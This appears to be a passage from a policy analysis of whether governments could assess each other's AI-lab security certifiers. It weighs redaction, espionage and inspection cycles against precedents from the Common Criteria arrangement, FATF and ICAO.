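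One government could feasibly inspect AI labs directly. Apollo's plan called for six people for four months, or two person-years. Inspecting all six companies in the accord on that scale would take twelve person-years, so a staff of twelve could do it every year. Security inspections might need a larger staff than Apollo's plan did, but even three times as many people, 36, would be a small agency.

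| | Common Criteria products | Six AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number to examine | 1,631 active certificates | 6 |
| Certifiers to assess | 18 | 1, if all six answer to an American certifier |
| Peer assessment, on site | 180 working days every five years | 10 working days every five years |
| Examining everything directly | About $326 million at $200,000 each | About 12 working years |

Peer assessment is still far cheaper on these figures, so the third premise's claim about cost is true as stated. But the saving matters much less when a government can afford the alternative, which gives it first-hand evidence. A government would be very unlikely to accept an uncertain inference about whether a foreign lab can protect its weights just to save a dozen inspectors' salaries.

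The figures for peer assessment also leave out the work of the certifier, which has to license auditors, read their reports and keep specialists on staff. Common Criteria schemes spread this work over many products, but an American certifier for AI labs might oversee six audits a year. With a staff of eight, it would use eight person-years of work on those six audits, on top of the auditors' own work. That would nearly be enough staff to carry out the inspections directly.

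One objection to direct inspection is that many governments would want to take part. If all 36 members of the CCRA sent their own teams, they would need 432 working years between them, and each AI lab would have to host 36 inspections. A single joint team would avoid this and need only a third of a working year from each member, so peer assessment would not be the only way to avoid duplicate work.

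The small number of labs would help peer assessment in one way, because foreign assessors could read every audit file. If the American certifier oversaw one of its six audits badly, and assessors recognize a badly overseen audit half the time, they would have a 17% chance of catching it by reading two files at random and a 50% chance by reading all six. The certifier also could not hide its failures by choosing which files to show, as an applicant to the CCRA can.

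### If a state admits foreign experts only to its certifier

Defenders of the CCRA's method can answer that the comparison with direct inspection is irrelevant if no state would allow such inspections. A government may be willing to admit foreign experts to its certifier's office but not to an AI lab. The experts can read selected documents in a supervised meeting room at the office, whereas in a lab they might see equipment, meet staff with valuable knowledge or find a weakness that their own intelligence service could exploit.

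The CCRA provides some support for this reply, since its participants include countries whose certifiers belong to intelligence or defence agencies. Their participation does not show that any of them would let foreign assessors walk through a data centre where a company trains its best model.

This is the best argument for copying the method, and it makes the third premise easier to defend. If direct inspection is impossible, an indirect check only has to be better than nothing. It probably would be, since assessors who read six complete audit reports could at least tell whether the certifier had questioned the reports.

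The reply is weaker for close allies, who might agree to a joint inspection of a few rooms or records. It also depends on the certifier's files being less sensitive than the lab itself. An audit report that describes a lab's unfixed weaknesses could be more useful to a spy than a tour of the building, so a state might restrict access to both.

The reply also does not supply the missing standard or certifier. Washington currently has no office overseeing security audits of AI labs for Canadian experts to assess. From 2028, Canada will be able to read the redacted audit reports that Illinois requires developers to publish, but it will have to judge for itself whether the auditors did their work properly.

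## Whether states would open their AI auditors to each other and act on the findings

Suppose the United States set up an office to license AI auditors and review their reports, and had six finished audits on file. Canadian and German experts would have to read those files to assess the office. The US government would have to trust them with the contents, accept their report even if it was unfavourable, and respond before it was out of date. CCRA members already let foreign officials read their certifiers' files, but a leaked file showing how to steal a leading AI model would do much more harm than one about a firewall.

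### What one audit file would reveal

In a hypothetical case, an auditor spent ten weeks examining how an American AI lab protected its model weights and found that a nightly backup copied the weights to a server that forty contractors could reach. The lab replied that none of the contractors had a password for the server and promised to move the backups within six months. The certifier asked how the lab knew that nobody could steal a password, received a two-page answer and approved the audit.

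To judge whether the certifier should have accepted that answer, the foreign assessors would need the same pages that a spy would need to learn about the server.

The table lists each item in the file and shows what would be left if the certifier handed over a redacted copy, as the CCRA allows.

| Item in the file | What assessors could learn | What an attacker could learn | What a redacted copy would leave |
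|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the audit | Whether the auditor examined the right systems | Which systems nobody examined | Types of system, without names or locations |
| Work plan and hours | Whether the effort was plausible | Almost nothing | Everything |
| List of people who can copy the weights | Whether two managers approved each person | Whom to bribe or blackmail | Numbers in place of names |
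| Network diagram | Whether the auditor understood the layout | A route to the weights | Almost nothing |
| Finding about the backup server | Whether the auditor judged the weakness correctly | A way in, until the lab moves the backups | "One serious weakness, still open" |
| Certifier's question and the lab's answer | Whether the certifier pressed hard enough | More detail about the weakness | Proof that the certifier asked something |
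| Statements on conflicts of interest | Whether the auditor was independent | Almost nothing | Everything |

Assessors can check a redacted access list for two approvals without knowing anyone's name. Redaction works badly for the exchange about the backup server, which is the best evidence in the file of the certifier's judgement. Assessors with redacted copies could still catch a certifier that kept no records or hired auditors with a stake in the lab, but they could hardly judge how good the certifier's questions were.

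If assessors with full files had a 50% chance of catching one bad audit among the six, redaction might cut it to 20%.

A recent assessment shows how much a lab may want to remove. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had seen this evidence, so the redactions did not weaken its conclusions, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. A file on unfixed security weaknesses would presumably need at least as much redaction.

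METR had also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Peer assessors could likewise mark each conclusion that rests on material they could not read, so that other governments would know how far to rely on it.

Assessors can also sign non-disclosure agreements. These might stop an assessor from passing secrets to a company or a newspaper, but they offer little protection against the assessor's own government. Canada's Common Criteria certifier, for example, is part of the country's signals intelligence agency. If one of its assessors told a colleague about the backup server, the Americans would probably never find out.

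Limiting assessors to the certifier's records would keep them away from the lab's computers and staff. But those records would put details of six labs' weaknesses in one office. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every frontier lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. A certifier would need less access than that, but its files would attract spies even if no foreign assessor ever visited.

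The fear that assessors would spy has some historical basis. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, to discover technological secrets. According to the paper, the agency later persuaded governments to share intelligence with it by giving only a few employees access, making them sign non-disclosure agreements, punishing breaches and letting governments brief its director general in private. Trager and colleagues expect similar measures to help with AI, but doubt that they would fully solve the problem.

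Delaying access could also help. Once the lab had moved its backups, assessors could read the full exchange about the server in a supervised room, without taking copies. The pages would then be much less useful to an attacker, although they might still reveal the lab's habits. But the assessors would learn nothing about weaknesses the lab never fixed, which may matter most.

If access were delayed and limited to a few trusted readers, foreign assessors could probably see enough to judge a certifier without learning how to steal from a lab. The home government would still have to trust those readers to keep the material secret, so the fourth premise depends on which governments send them.

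### Between allies

The CCRA's founders (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and Germany) were used to cooperating before they signed it, and they could build on the same habits if they wanted to assess each other's AI certifiers. Trager and colleagues call an agreement among aligned states a "club". They expect its members to share more information, and to trust each other's judgement more when they cannot share it. A club would also be quicker to set up, though states outside it would have less reason to accept its standards.

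Allies might still be too dependent on the United States to be frank. If Canadian assessors concluded that the American certifier had been approving poor audits, the Canadian government would have to explain why its departments used models from the labs concerned. There may be no good substitute, since all six companies in the September accord are American, so the government would be tempted to ask its assessors for milder wording.

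On the other hand, Canada would have no AI certifier of its own, so it would not have to fear a harsh assessment in return. That fear is one reason for leniency in almost every assessment under the CCRA.

American behaviour in aviation is mildly encouraging. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees the safety of its airlines and airports. The Air Current reports that ICAO audited the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) while lawmakers were criticizing the FAA's oversight of the aircraft maker Boeing. The United States allowed the audit even though a bad result would have been especially embarrassing then. But ICAO raised no significant safety concern, so the case does not show how the United States would respond to one.

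Close allies also have other sources of information. Canadian officials could compare the certifier's files with the reports that Illinois will publish, news of security incidents and their own intelligence. An American certifier that hid a bad audit would therefore risk being caught by the governments whose trust it needed most.

Allies therefore seem fairly likely to report honestly when they find poor records, thin reports or too few staff. The fifth premise is much less safe when a finding would lead several governments to stop using a leading American model. The CCRA's history offers no reassurance, because no member is known to have lost its issuer status against its will.

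### Between the United States and China

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026. They talked about guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The two governments held their first dedicated AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

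Later that month the presidents met in Washington. The White House announced that the countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a weaker result, in which the two sides would continue their dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told reporters there were "no specific new AI developments". In its own account, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China referred to continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI.

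In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

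None of these accounts mentions inspections, exchanges of audit reports or visits to each other's auditors. If the communication channel works, China and the United States could use it to tell each other that someone had stolen a dangerous model, but neither could check whether the other was reporting everything.

States would risk far more by opening their AI auditors to each other than they do by opening their aviation regulators. If a Chinese expert found a weakness in an American AI lab's defences, China's intelligence services could exploit it, and China is one of the states those defences are meant to stop. An American expert in Beijing would pose the same risk to China. A fault in American aviation oversight is of no use to China, which gains nothing when an American airliner crashes.

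Each government would also have good reason to distrust what it was shown. China could prepare one exemplary audit file and hide the others, and the United States might not know how many files there should be. The United States could use an unfavourable finding to argue for more export controls, so China would have a strong reason to block it.

Defenders of cooperation can point out that rivals already accept common rules in other fields. The United States and China both belong to ICAO, and Trager and colleagues note that Chinese law recognizes foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. They also argue that the great powers share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping dangerous AI from smaller groups that might threaten them. A criminal gang that stole weights from a Chinese lab, for example, could attack targets in both countries.

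This shared interest could support a limited exchange in which each government tells the other how many labs it has audited, when, and which standard the auditors used. A false answer would be hard to detect, but even honest answers would reveal little of use to a spy. The CCRA provides no evidence that the two could go further, because China is not a member. For these two countries, the fifth premise is false for now, and a method that relies on each side reading the other's files would be of little use.

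### A five-year cycle and a 3.6-month doubling time

METR measures AI progress partly by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Over m months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6).

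| Step under the CCRA | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot on a new scheme | 75 days | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| Corrections after a shadow certification | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| Application to vote, with corrections | About a year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Time between periodic assessments | 5 years | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

The five-year figure is not a forecast, because something would probably slow the trend before late 2031. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, and at this pace they would by then complete tasks worth about 1,400 years of full-time work. But even if the doubling time lengthened to a year, the horizon would grow 32-fold between two assessments five years apart.

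Time horizons don't measure how well AI can break into a lab, and defenders can use better models too. Still, much of hacking is software work. An auditor might conclude in January that a lab could keep out skilled criminals, but by December the same criminals might have much more capable tools.

Peer assessment could remain useful as AI models change because it examines the certifier, whose good practices should last longer than any list of attacks. A certifier that was independent, kept full records and challenged weak answers in 2026 may well do the same in 2028, whatever models exist by then. Its technical knowledge will go out of date much faster. Governments could therefore assess the certifier's organization every few years but update the attacks that auditors must test several times a year.

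They could also assess the whole certifier more often. The next table is based on the assumption that each visit takes 40 working days, with two assessors each spending a week on site and three weeks reading and writing. It also uses a 1% chance that a visit leads to a serious leak, which is only a guess.

| Schedule for one certifier | Visits in five years | Assessors' work per year | Chance of a serious leak in five years |
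|---|---|---|---|
| Every five years | 1 | 8 days | 1% |
| Every year | 5 | 40 days | 5% |
| Every three months | 20 | 160 days | 18% |

Even quarterly visits would take less work than one full-time job, so salaries are no obstacle. Leaks are a more serious problem, since each visit gives someone another chance to copy a file. If the certifier had six months to correct its faults, as the CCRA allows new schemes, quarterly visits would also be too frequent to be useful, because the next team would arrive before the certifier had dealt with the last report. A yearly visit seems a reasonable compromise, though the time horizon would still grow about tenfold between visits.

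Alternatively, certain events could trigger a check, such as a theft of weights, the departure of half the certifier's staff or the release of a much more capable model. If each of the six companies released two such models a year and each release prompted a full visit, assessors would spend 480 working days a year, or a little over two full-time jobs. If two assessors instead spent two days each reading only the new audit file after each release, the total would fall to 48 days.

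Such triggers can fail because a government may conceal the event. Everyone can see the public release of a model, but a lab can hide a theft, and its government might prefer to help. Checks after a release would also miss a powerful model that a company used only internally. Triggers therefore work best when added to a regular schedule of checks.

Faster visits achieve little if no one acts on the findings. An agreement on AI labs could accept a certifier for only one year at a time, whereas acceptance under the CCRA has no expiry date. A certifier that refused an assessment would then lose its status when the year ended, without anyone having to accuse it. Renewal should probably take a majority vote, because a requirement for unanimity would let one hostile government block it.

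### How finance and aviation regulators audit each other

Two international regimes already examine national supervisors and attach consequences to the results.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its method resembles the CCRA's in that member states agree to apply these standards and undergo peer review. Reviewers look at a country's laws and at whether its authorities achieve results. Trager and colleagues describe the second part as an assessment of 11 "immediate outcomes". The FATF publishes its evaluations and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

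Under its latest procedures, the FATF evaluates countries every six years and gives priority to those with higher risks, larger financial sectors or outdated assessments. A country has three years to correct its main failings before it may be publicly listed, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*.

Compared with the CCRA, the FATF has public results, a known penalty and a test of whether supervision works. It also shows that peers can criticize each other openly, which weakens the claim that peer assessors must be lenient. But it is no faster, and during three years of corrections the AI time horizon would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold.

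ICAO began auditing national safety oversight on 1 January 1999, after states raised concerns in 1992 that some governments could not supervise their own airlines. Its assembly called for "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonised" audits of every member, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. The programme initially covered only a few areas, such as personnel licensing. It has since moved from fixed cycles to continuous monitoring.

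States took time to accept publication of their aviation safety audit results. ICAO launched a website for the results about seven years after the first audits, and all its members had agreed to post theirs by mid-2008, according to AeroSafety World (2008). Some posted a full report and others only a one-page chart. Anyone can now look up a country's scores in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*.

If ICAO finds a serious gap that a state does not quickly fix, it publishes a "significant safety concern". Like an adverse report on a Common Criteria certifier, this warning is about oversight. It means that the state does not supervise its airlines and aircraft well enough, though any particular one may still be safe. Thailand received such a warning after reportedly meeting only 21 of 100 criteria (Payload Asia, *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*).

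ICAO leaves punishment to its members. If the FAA decides that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues report that China and the European Union have related policies. The FAA relies partly on its own assessments, much as the American certifier NIAP reviews some products again after another member of the Common Criteria arrangement has certified them.

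| | CCRA | FATF | ICAO safety audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a member refuse? | Yes, it must consent in writing | Members agree to peer review when they join | No, audits are mandatory |
| What can the public see? | No assessment results | Evaluations and lists of failing countries | Scores and serious concerns |
| How often? | About every five years | Every six years, with priority for higher risks | Continuous monitoring |
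| What follows a bad result? | Corrections, or loss of issuing status after a vote | Up to three years to correct it, then possible listing | A public warning, and other states may bar airlines |

ICAO publishes detailed scores from its aviation safety audits, but it keeps the results of its audits of aviation security, which concerns protection against deliberate attacks, confidential because published gaps could help attackers. An AI lab security audit is much closer to the second kind. Governments could publish when they last assessed an AI certifier and whether it passed, but publishing detailed scores would carry similar risks.

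Aviation's penalties may also be harder to apply to AI. The United States can do without flights by Thai airlines more easily than Canada can do without American AI models. Threatening to deny market access is most effective when a large buyer does it to a small supplier, but the countries with the most advanced AI labs are large suppliers.

### Certifying countries for AI

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed adapting these regimes to AI. States would create an International AI Organization, which would certify countries instead of individual companies or models. It would check that a country had written international standards into law and could enforce them. The proposal covers only civilian AI, because governments would be slower to accept limits on their armed forces.

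The standards could require each country to license three kinds of activity:

- **Models:** A company would need approval to develop and deploy a model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- **Companies:** A company that trains such models would have to show that its systems are secure.
- **Data centres:** The operator of a large data centre, for example one with more than 1,000 advanced chips, would have to protect models against attack and refuse to serve unlicensed companies.

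National regulators would carry out the inspections, so the international organization would not need to enter the most advanced labs. A country without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies. This option, which the CCRA lacks, would help the many states that could never sustain their own certifier.

Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A stronger version would make these restrictions a condition of certification. Penalties would then apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to change its own law first. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch and could collapse if one large market left.

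The proposal deals with consequences much better than the CCRA does, but it is less convincing about secrecy. To judge whether American regulators enforce the standards, the organization would have to see how they handled actual cases, such as the backup server in our example. It would then face the same choice between redacted files that show little and complete ones that reveal too much. Trager and colleagues expect states to withhold some information, and suggest that states could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons for it, which would require the organization to take the standard on trust.

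It also needs the largest AI powers to take part. If the United States stayed out, the other members would have to stop importing products that contained American AI, which they would be very reluctant to do. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA does. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give more influence over inspections to the countries that most need to be inspected.

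Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the organization's structure within six months of a global summit. ICAO began its first audits more than six years after its members raised concerns, even though states already agreed on what safe aviation required. More than three years after the proposal, states do not appear to have created such an organization for AI.

Later work has mostly explored parts of the idea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) returns to the FATF as a way to coordinate national oversight of computing power without a treaty. It rates two measures as especially suitable for domestic regulation: requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and using the companies' own records of customers' computing use. Foreign reviewers could probably check such measures from paperwork, without learning how a lab protects its weights. But developers could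 split a training run among several providers to avoid notice, much as money launderers split up payments.

Governments are still far from agreeing on common standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these governments address similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea combine a property of the model with a numerical threshold. A body that certified countries would have to decide whether such different laws achieve the same result, which is easier to do by judging outcomes, as the FATF does, than by comparing legal texts.

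Researchers have also begun to rate countries without waiting for an official body to do so. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) offers a framework for judging whether a country is ready for independent verification of AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on international cooperation, including whether the national accreditation body has signed an international recognition agreement and whether the country has cooperated on AI investigations or shared information with others since 2024. A country could meet these criteria without ever letting a foreign expert read an audit of an AI lab.
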